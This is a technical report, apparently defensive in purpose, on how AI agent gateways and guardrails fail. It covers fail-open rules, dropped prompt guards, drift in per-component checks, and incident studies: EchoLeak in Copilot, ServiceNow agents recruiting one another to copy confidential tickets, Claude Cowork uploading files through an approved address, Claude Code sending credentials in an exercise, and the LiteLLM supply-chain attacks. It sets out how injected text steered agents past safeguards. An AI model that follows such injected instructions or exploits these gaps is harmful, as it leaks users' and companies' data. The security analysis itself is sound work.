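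### What stateless MCP removes

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 removed protocol sessions. A client no longer opens with a handshake or sends a session identifier. Each request carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so a gateway does not need to keep track of which server a client was using. Version 1.4 of agentgateway, which supports the revision, came out the day before, according to *Agentgateway out the gate with support for the 2026-07-28 MCP specification* (Suez, 2026).

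Without protocol sessions, a gateway cannot attach a session to the wrong backend. The revision does not fix the faults in translation and in partly read requests, which do not depend on sessions. Login systems, rate limits and applications can also keep their own state, and somebody still has to tie that state to the right user.

Older clients will remain in use for some time. Agentgateway supports both versions and decides from each request which one applies. Its developers therefore now maintain two paths through the same controls and have to apply any fix or new check to both.

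If a gateway checks only the copies of the method and tool name in the HTTP headers, the old mismatch could return. The revision also lets servers specify how long clients should keep a list of tools before requesting it again. Until that time runs out, an agent's model may read a tool description that the server has already changed.

### What advisories can and cannot establish

An advisory with a tested fix is strong evidence that a fault existed, but it does not show how many companies had the affected configuration, whether anyone exploited it, or how common such faults are elsewhere.

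Agentgateway appears often here partly because its code, tests and advisories are public and Guan and spacewander examined it. A closed product with no advisories may have the same faults that nobody has looked for. Comparing products by number of advisories would therefore penalise the well-audited ones.

Spacewander's result is a little more informative, since all four gateways tested had the fault. But even if the four were a random sample, the true share of gateways with the fault could plausibly be anywhere from about half to all. Researchers also tend to choose popular projects with features that look risky.

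Severity scores rate what an attacker could do to the gateway under general assumptions, so they may not reflect the risk to a particular company. A fault rated 3.7 could matter a great deal if it defeats a company's only check against hostile tool calls, while one rated 8.1 does not affect a company with a single backend.

### Fail open and fail closed

When a check breaks, times out or receives something it cannot evaluate, it either fails open and lets the traffic through or fails closed and stops it. Some products let operators choose between the two explicitly, but the wording of a rule can also determine the outcome without anyone noticing.

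agentgateway's *HTTP authorization* treats an expression that it cannot evaluate as false, with different results for its three types of rule:

| Type of rule | Normal effect | Effect when the expression fails to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Blocks a request that matches | Does not block (fails open) |
| Require | Blocks a request that does not match | Blocks (fails closed) |
| Allow | Permits a request that matches | Gives no permission, so the request needs another allow rule |

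Suppose the company wants only its support group to use the customer database. It could deny every caller whose group is not "support", or require that the group is "support". The two rules have the same effect when every caller's credentials include a group. If a caller's credentials include no group, the deny rule lets the request through, while the require rule blocks it. For this reason, agentgateway's *Authorization* advises against deny rules for most purposes.

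The same mistake occurred in the gateway's own handling of login tokens. Before version 1.5, when an operator required tokens to come from a particular issuer, the gateway checked the issuer only if the token named one, so a token with no issuer passed. Version 1.5 made both the issuer and intended audience fields compulsory (agentgateway).

If a guard relies on another company's classifier, it must either stop the agents when the classifier is down (failing closed) or let their inputs through unchecked (failing open). Failing closed is disruptive because an agent's task can involve many checked calls. If the classifier fails once in 1,000 calls, a task with 50 checked calls has a chance of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent, of being interrupted at least once. Retries would reduce this if failures are brief. Failing open avoids the interruptions but leaves inputs unchecked during an outage,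 which an attacker may be able to cause by overloading the classifier.

In December 2026, agentgateway's guards failed closed by default, blocking requests when an outside service returned an error. They did this even in audit mode, so an operator who tested a new guard in that mode to avoid disrupting users could still block them if the classifier was unreachable (agentgateway). Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* also fails closed.

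Version 1.6 changed how the gateway handles a guard failure during a streamed response. A model can send its answer piece by piece, and the gateway can hold back each piece until a guard has read it. In 1.5, if the guard's provider failed, the gateway still passed the text to the client. From 1.6 it rejects the text unless the operator chooses otherwise (agentgateway). Guards for streamed responses are off by default, so the stricter setting helps only operators who have turned them on.

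Guards on streamed responses leave gaps even when they are turned on. The gateway releases text about every 1,024 bytes and cannot take back what it has already sent if a later piece is forbidden. A guard that normally replaces sensitive text with a placeholder has no effect on a stream, and the gateway records no event. Guards on streams can also read only message text, so if the email agent's model streams a proposed tool call, the guard does not read the recipients.

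### Policies that lose their guards inside one gateway

A central gateway is meant to keep copies of a policy from drifting apart. One gateway may still apply many policies, set for the whole company, a route, a backend or a model, and it needs rules for combining them.

Until version 1.5, if an operator set even one field of an AI policy directly on a backend, agentgateway dropped every field of the separate AI policy attached to that backend, including the prompt guards. A developer who only wanted a shorter name for a model could have switched off the company's injection filter for that backend, even though each policy looked correct on its own.

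Since version 1.5, the two policies merge field by field, and the backend's value applies where both set the same field (agentgateway). This fixes the case of the shorter name, but the gateway does not merge the contents of the guards field. If the company's policy sets an injection filter and a backend's policy sets a search for credit card numbers, only the credit card search runs, because the backend's policy is more specific (agentgateway). The developer who adds that search probably does not intend to remove the injection filter.

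A proposal from Kube Agentic Networking, a project for managing agent traffic in Kubernetes clusters, would require every access policy that applies to a request to approve it, so a local team could add restrictions but not remove central ones. Letting the most specific value win is reasonable for settings such as a model's name, because a team may have good reasons to choose its own. For protective checks, running all of them is safer, although a false alarm in any one then stops the request.

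Status messages can hide such faults, because "accepted" means only that the gateway could read the policy, not that the policy does what its writer wanted. An earlier release of agentgateway fixed a bug that silently attached policies for a missing backend to the whole gateway (agentgateway). Before version 1.5, the gateway accepted timeout settings in another part of a policy, but they had no effect. An allow policy that refers to login tokens without configuring them blocks all traffic, yet the system still reports it as accepted and attached.

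Guards also skip nine of the 14 types of route in the December documentation, and run on a tenth only if streaming guards are on. Some of these exceptions matter less than others. For example, an injection in a token-counting request does no harm, because the model does not act on the text. But the request still sends the whole conversation to the provider, without a check by any guard meant to keep personal data inside the company.

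Other vendors document similar exceptions. TrueFoundry does not apply output guards to streamed responses, or any guards to speech and realtime requests. According to Cloudflare's *Supported model types*, its gateway checks only the prompt when it cannot recognise a model's type. The coverage of Fiddler's guards for agentgateway depends on the client's message format. A calling program's choice of streaming or message format can therefore determine how much of its traffic the company checks.

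An upgrade can change what an unedited policy does:

| Version | Change in agentgateway | Effect on an unchanged configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Rules can read a body only if all of it fits in memory | Deny rules stop matching on oversized requests |
| 1.5 | AI policies merge field by field | Prompt guards that were dropped start to run |
| 1.5 | Login tokens must name an issuer if the policy specifies one | Tokens without an issuer stop working |
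| 1.6 | A failed provider guard stops a streamed response | An outage at the provider interrupts streams |

Most of these changes make the gateway stricter, which is good for security, but an operator who runs into an unexpected block after an upgrade may be tempted to turn the check off.

GitHub's tool for running agents in code repositories changed even faster. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 18 March reports that version 0.60.0 replaced an automatic "lockdown" setting with a minimum level of trust for the content that agents may read, "approved" for public repositories and "none" for private and internal ones. Version 0.62.2 removed the manual lockdown setting two days after that release, according to GitHub's next *Weekly Update* (2026). The new levels allow finer control, but a company whose security instructions were written around lockdown had to revise them within the week. The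 default for private repositories also relies on hostile text being unlikely there, which would be a mistake for a repository that stores complaints from a public form.

### Drift among per-component checks

When checks run inside individual agents and tools, each component can become outdated separately. For example, the fixes to MCP's Go and Python SDKs protect a component only after its developer installs the new version.

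Checks can also become outdated without being edited, because the tools they cover change. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) merged several tools on its MCP server. For example, a single tool for writing issues replaced the separate tools for creating and updating them, with a parameter that specifies the operation. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) consolidated the tools for managing projects, which cut the space their descriptions take up in a model's context by about half.

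Suppose a company had a check that blocked the old tool for creating issues. After the tools for creating and updating issues are merged, no tool has that name, so the check never runs and an agent can create issues with the new tool. If the company instead had a list of permitted tools, the new tool would not be on it, the agent would be unable to create or update issues, and somebody would notice and correct the list. However, a company that wants to permit updates but not new issues would now have to check the new tool's parameter as well as its name.

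The effect of small lapses grows with the number of components. If each of n components independently has a chance p of running the current check, the chance that all of them do is pⁿ. With 30 components and a chance of 98 percent each,

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

so about 45 percent of the time at least one component has an outdated check. A chance of 98 percent sounds careful. It corresponds to each component being out of date for about one week a year. To have all 30 current 95 percent of the time, each would need a chance of 99.8 percent.

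Independence is the weakest assumption in this calculation. Components often share a library or a release process, so they become outdated together and are repaired together. The next table assumes that every separately updated unit has the same 98 percent chance and that traffic is spread evenly:

| Arrangement | Every check is current | Average share of traffic behind an outdated check |
|---|---|---|
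| 30 components, each updated separately | 55% | 2% |
| 27 updated together, three separately | 92% | 2% |
| One gateway for all | 98% | 2% |

The average exposure is the same in all three rows. Separate components often have a small gap somewhere, while a single gateway rarely has one, but its gaps affect every agent. If an attacker can search for whichever component is outdated, separate components are far worse. If the company could survive a leak from one agent but not from all of them at once, the gateway's rare failure may be the greater danger. The policy-merging fault before version 1.5 was a central error of this sort. It could affect every company with the same combination of settings, although a single fix repaired it for everyone who upgraded.

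The calculation also assumes that every component is equally likely to be current, but an agent that nobody maintains is much more likely to be outdated. If 29 components are current 99.9 percent of the time and one is current only half the time, the average is still about 98 percent, but all 30 are current only 49 percent of the time. This case is more hopeful than the first because the company can find the neglected agent and fix or retire it.

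### Remedies for drift

Many teams keep policies as code in version-controlled files, so that reviewers can read each change and every component can load the same file. Sharing one file prevents copies from differing by accident, but a software update can still change what the policy does. Version 1.5 of agentgateway changed the effect of existing policies without any edit to them, so a review of the files would not have revealed the change.

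Tests of behaviour address that problem. The simplest test is to send a harmless request that the policy must refuse, before real traffic starts. *guardscope* does this before each measurement. One such request is too few for a gateway. Agentgateway has four guarded conversation formats, each with streamed and ordinary responses and with requests below and above the size limit, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations for each policy. A company could test all of them after every upgrade, and this would take little time because the requests are fixed. The tests would still miss a fault that appears only when two sessions or two policies interact, such as Guan's session fault, which needed two routes to appear.

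Denying by default makes drift easier to notice. When a tool is new or renamed, or a field is missing, the request is refused and a user complains, whereas a blocklist would let the change go unnoticed. Denying by default also causes more interruptions, so companies that cannot accept them everywhere could use it only for tools that send data out or change records.

To help find forgotten components, a company can list its agents and tools and compare the list with the traffic it observes. According to Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview*, to grant or deny access to a service that is not in the agent registry, an administrator has to name it explicitly in a rule. A rule written for registered services therefore does not cover a forgotten, unregistered one.

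Agentgateway has a command that prints the configuration a running gateway has actually loaded, and another that traces a request and lists the policies applied to it (agentgateway). It also counts guard checks, and a company could compare that count with the number of requests on its model provider's bill. If the provider charged for 10,000 conversation requests and the gateway's guard ran on 9,400, then the other 600 bypassed the gateway or passed through it on a route without guards.

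GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg@v0.2.0* is a gateway whose guards restrict what agents can read and where they can write. Version 0.2.5 added a daily automated audit of the filtering (GitHub). Version 0.2.8 began detecting and logging guard crashes and marking the crashed guard as failed, so that the failure would not spread unnoticed (GitHub). The release notes give no figures for what the audit found or how long a guard could have been broken before anyone knew.

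The evidence for all these remedies comes from advisories and release notes, in which developers describe a fault and a sensible repair, sometimes with a test to keep the fault from returning. These documents contain no comparison of companies that use a remedy with companies that do not. The case for adopting refusal tests first is the strongest, because they would have directly caught several of the recorded faults, including the oversized requests and the dropped prompt guards.

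Greenberg, in *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, suggests starting from an action instead of a list of tools. For sending email, the company would list every route an agent could use and the identity the mail service receives on each one. The mail service itself should then refuse anything that identity isn't allowed to do. In the support assistant, this would put the rule about outside recipients at the last point before the mail leaves, where it would still apply if the gateway had stopped running its guards or the email agent were using last month's version of the check.

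## Incidents and observations from deployed systems

A check at the last point before data leaves a system helps only if it tests the right thing. Researchers have shown that Microsoft 365 Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Cowork could leak data through destinations their vendors had approved, much as in ForcedLeak. These cases, a finding about ServiceNow's agents and two attacks on the LiteLLM gateway all come from production software. They show how several checks behave together in a real product, which benchmarks rarely do, but they don't show how often such failures happen.

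### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and adding what it finds to the model's context. In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found that an outsider could send an employee an email that later made Copilot leak other data from that context. The attack worked when the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, even if the employee had not opened the email or clicked on anything.

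Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, lists four safeguards that failed to stop the leak:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep hostile instructions away from the model | It took the email for an ordinary business request |
| Link filter on answers | Remove links to outside addresses | It missed some link formats that the chat window accepted |
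| Browser rule on images | Load images only from approved addresses | One approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other addresses |
| Source references | Show the user which documents Copilot used | Text in the email could suppress the reference |

The classifier read the email and misjudged it. The link filter failed because it interpreted the answer differently from the chat window, a fault that also occurs in gateways. The browser rule worked as its developers wrote it, but its list of approved addresses did not limit what the services at those addresses could do.

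Aim Labs found ways past the four safeguards one at a time. An early version of the attack needed the employee to click on a link. A later one loaded an image automatically but needed the employee to accept an invitation to a website, and the final one needed neither. If an attack had an independent one in 20 chance of getting past each safeguard, it would get past all four about once in 160,000 tries. An attacker who could tell which safeguard stopped each attempt would need only about 20 tries per safeguard, or 80 in all.

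Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. INCIBE's entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now strips the link and image formats involved from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

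Customers could not have prevented the leak themselves. Ravia knows of no setting that would have stopped it, and because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, a customer's own gateway isn't on the path between the documents and the model. A second classifier inside Microsoft's system might well have made the same mistake. Labels recording where data came from would have been more promising, because the email came from outside the company and the files from inside. Reddy and Gujral recommend basing access control on the source of the data.

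### ServiceNow agents that recruit other agents

Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and pass on work they can't do themselves. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, tested what happens when a ticket contains hostile instructions, and The Hacker News (2025) reported the result in November.

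Costello created a user who could write tickets but not read other people's, and put hostile text in a ticket's description. An administrator then had an agent process the ticket. This agent could read and summarise tickets but not change them, so it recruited a second agent that could. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket. In other tests, agents gave a user administrator rights or sent records out by email.

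ServiceNow's access rules would have stopped the user from reading the confidential ticket directly, but they did not stop the agents, which by default act with the rights of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator. The rules applied the administrator's rights correctly, but nothing checked who had written the instruction.

ServiceNow's injection protection was on throughout. Costello doesn't say whether it flagged the text or would have blocked it if it had. ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (updated July 2025) describes a feature that detects and logs injection attempts, and blocks them only if an additional setting is enabled. The check may therefore have missed the attack in the ticket, or it may have detected the attack and only logged it.

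By March 2026, ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* (2026) gave "block and log" as the default action, except for custom skills, where administrators had to configure detection separately. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* (2026), updated on the same day, still describes logging as the default, so administrators need to check the actual setting. According to both documents, if the whole installation and a single skill have different settings, the stricter one applies, so a team can't weaken the central check by accident as it can in Foundry.

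ServiceNow told Costello that the agents had behaved as intended, and it clarified its documentation. AppOmni had a commercial interest in the finding, since it announced a monitoring product for ServiceNow's agents on 19 November (AppOmni (2025)). But ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, so AppOmni is not the only source for the finding.

AppOmni recommends requiring human approval for tools that edit records or send mail, and putting agents in separate teams so that an agent that reads tickets can't find one that edits them. Both changes would have helped without a better detector. By default, the platform grouped agents on the same channel into one team and let them find each other, often without anyone noticing. A graph that the administrator drew from memory would have left out those connections.

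### Data that left Claude Cowork through an approved address

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. It runs code on the user's desktop in a virtual machine (an isolated computer simulated in software), and a proxy limits which network addresses the code can reach. In January 2026, two days after the product's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that hidden instructions in a document the user had added could make the agent upload other files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The agent did not need a person's approval at any point.

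Cowork can't function without access to Anthropic's service, so the service's address had to be on the approved list. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes what appears to be the same disclosure. The proxy had checked the destination but not the account. Anthropic now recommends treating each approved address as permission to use everything available there, which in this case included uploads to any customer's account.

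The fix is another proxy inside the virtual machine that passes a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries that machine's token. Consistent with the end-to-end argument, Anthropic put the check there because its servers cannot distinguish a request made by Cowork from any other customer's, whereas the virtual machine has that information.

Hostile code can more easily tamper with a check inside the machine than with one outside it. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Cowork's virtual machine, but only two operate from outside its operating system and would still work if an agent took full control of that system.

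According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the flaw in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic doesn't mention this in its post. If this account is right, Anthropic released Cowork with a known flaw, and Cowork could reach far more of a user's files than the chat product could.

### Anthropic's argument for limits in the environment

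Anthropic concludes that designers should first limit what an agent can reach, through isolation, file permissions and network rules, and only then work on how the model behaves. Its best evidence is an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code and the employee ran it. One step in the prompt was to send the machine's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

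The text arrived as a user message, the channel that nearly every product checks by default. A classifier had nothing unusual to detect, because the instruction did come from the employee. Anthropic argues that only limits in the environment would have stopped the attack, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't access them. All 25 runs used one prompt that had already fooled one person, so they show how reliably that prompt worked, not how often such emails succeed.

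Anthropic has also found that human approval is less reliable than it looks. Users approved about 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, which could explain the high rate, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention the more requests they received. ServiceNow's customers could expect the same fatigue if they required approval for every change to a record.

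Anthropic limited Claude Code's access to files and the network. Claude Code could then work within those limits largely without asking for permission, which cut permission requests by 84 percent. Anthropic later added a classifier that can approve commands in the user's place. It blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands and misses about 17 percent of actions that exceed what the user wanted. Anthropic therefore presents the classifier as one layer of protection inside an isolated environment, not as a substitute for isolation.

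However, limits in the environment can also fail, as the proxy that let the files out of Cowork did. Anthropic reports that the standard components in its products held up, including the software that runs the virtual machine, while the parts it wrote itself had flaws. Designers can reduce this risk by using well-tested components where they exist, but someone still has to write the list of approved addresses.

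Anthropic also describes three flaws, reported by outside researchers between mid-2025 and January 2026, in which Claude Code processed a project's files before asking whether the user trusted the project. In the simplest one, a settings file in a downloaded project could contain a command that ran at startup without passing through the model, so the command would have bypassed an input classifier. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by postponing the processing until the user had answered.

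### The attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is open-source software that gives applications a single interface to many model providers. Developers can use it as a library or run it as a gateway. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the package. They were available for about 40 minutes and contained code to steal passwords, cloud credentials and access keys from any machine that ran them (LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026)).

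The attackers had replaced part of the software that a company might trust to run its checks, so they did not need to mislead a model or a classifier. They probably got in through another security tool. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the project's build system used Trivy, a scanner that looks for flaws in software. The build system was not set to use a particular version of Trivy, so it ran a malicious one. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The malicious scanner could read these credentials, and the attackers used them to publish their own versions of LiteLLM.

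The build system was itself a central point, and it held more credentials than any one step needed. LiteLLM has since begun to separate the steps, replace permanent credentials with short-lived ones, and sign its releases so users can verify where they came from.

The incident shows only part of what a company loses when attackers compromise its gateway. LiteLLM's official gateway image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was unaffected because it specifies exact package versions. The machines at risk were those where somebody had installed the package without specifying a version, or where another program had installed it as a dependency. These machines could include gateways that companies had built themselves, since the malicious code was in the package's gateway module.

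Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, was the first organisation to acknowledge being a victim of this campaign, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected but published no count. An extortion group says it has up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it is unclear how the group obtained the data, so the whole loss can't safely be attributed to LiteLLM.

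An attack a month later is better evidence that criminals want a gateway's stored keys. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) describes a flaw that let anyone who could connect to a LiteLLM gateway query its database without logging in. Clark's employer, the security firm Sysdig, recorded the first attempt to exploit it 36 hours after the advisory appeared in GitHub's global database. The attacker went straight for three tables, which held the keys the gateway issues to its users, the company's keys for model providers, and the gateway's own settings. Clark found no sign that the attacker used any keys from the database, and so does not report a confirmed theft. Version 1.83.7 fixed the flaw.

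The two attacks support opposite conclusions about whether to keep provider keys at the gateway. The March package would have done less damage on a developer's laptop that held only a key issued by the gateway, because the company could cancel that key without replacing its provider keys. But the April attacker targeted a table that could hold all of a company's provider keys. A company that keeps its secrets at the gateway to prevent bypass, as in *aiAuthZ*, must therefore protect the gateway as carefully as those secrets require.

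Clark recommends keeping such gateways off the public internet. A gateway-issued key works from any network address by default, so a company could make stolen keys less useful by accepting each one only from known machines.

### Unregistered tool servers, keys and agents

FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malicious LiteLLM package, found it through a tool server on a developer's laptop. The developer's code editor, Cursor, started the server, which depended on LiteLLM (FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026)). The server downloaded the malicious version six minutes after the attackers uploaded it (FutureSearch). A bug in the malicious code then crashed the laptop, which prompted the engineer to investigate. Without the bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for longer.

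A company's tool gateway could not have prevented this, because the harm occurred when the server started, before any tool call. A register of approved tool servers would have helped only if it also fixed each server's package versions. Anthropic argues that local tools are easier to audit than remote ones, since a company can read the code and keep a tested version. That holds if the server's dependencies are also fixed, but FutureSearch's server could start with different code from one day to the next, much as a remote server can.

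Cowork's tool servers originally ran inside its virtual machine. Anthropic moved the local ones out because they were hard to audit there, tended to break when the machine was updated, and sometimes needed other programs on the desktop. Administrators now decide which servers to allow, as they would with other software. Isolation also makes it harder to compile an inventory, because desktop security programs can't inspect what happens inside the virtual machine and the logs administrators can export arrive after the fact.

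The key used in the Cowork attack belonged to the attacker, so neither a complete inventory of the company's provider keys nor a search for misuse of those keys would have found it. Monitoring the company's bill from its provider would not have revealed the uploads either, because they went to another customer's account. The new proxy works because it accepts only one known token.

Unregistered agents are the least well documented of these problems. Clark writes that application teams frequently set up LiteLLM and similar gateways outside security review, sometimes with keys for production systems. This is plausible, but it should count as a practitioner's impression because Clark gives no figures or method and Sysdig sells security monitoring.

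After the phishing exercise, Anthropic staff discussed the working prompt in the company's Slack until somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text. This applied the marker-phrase test to an unplanned input channel.

### Types of failure and the placements that would have helped

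The table classifies each case and lists a change that would probably have altered its outcome. These are judgements about designs, since nobody has rerun the attacks with the checks moved.

| Case | Route in | Type of failure | Change that would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Retrieved email | Misclassification, then gaps in the output checks | Labels that keep outside text and internal data apart |
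| ServiceNow | Ticket text | Misclassification, or detection without blocking | Separate teams, or approval at the agent that edits records |
| Cowork | Document added by the user | Misclassification of an outgoing request | A check on the account, inside the virtual machine |
| Phishing exercise | User message | Misclassification of a request the user really made | Network and file limits around the agent |
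| Claude Code settings | Project file | Bypass, because the file took effect before the check | The same check, placed before the file is read |
| LiteLLM package | Software download | Compromise of the checker | Fixed versions and separate build steps |
| LiteLLM database | Login request | Attempted compromise of the checker | A gateway that outsiders can't connect to |

Moving the input classifier to a central gateway would not obviously have changed any of these outcomes. In most of the injection cases, the useful change is to limit what the agent can do after reading the text. The Claude Code flaws are the exception, because they depended on the order of two steps.

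Although the vendors have confirmed the main facts, the cases in the table are not a representative sample, so they don't show that bypass is rare. Security researchers look for ways past the defences that vendors advertise, so they mostly find checks that read a text and misjudge it. Aim Security, AppOmni, PromptArmor and Sysdig also sell protection against the kind of problem they reported.

These cases also do not provide a failure rate. If a classifier stops 9,999 hostile emails and misses one, the public is likely to hear only about the one it missed. Official records often lack the detail needed for a comparison. For example, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes another Copilot flaw, from June 2026, in almost the same words as the record for EchoLeak, and does not name the input channel or the check that failed.

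Bypasses caused by how a company sets up its own systems are probably the most under-reported. If a developer gives an email agent its own provider key, no vendor issues an advisory, because the flaw is in one company's system and not in a product. An attack that uses the bypass may also leave little trace. Anthropic warns that once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.
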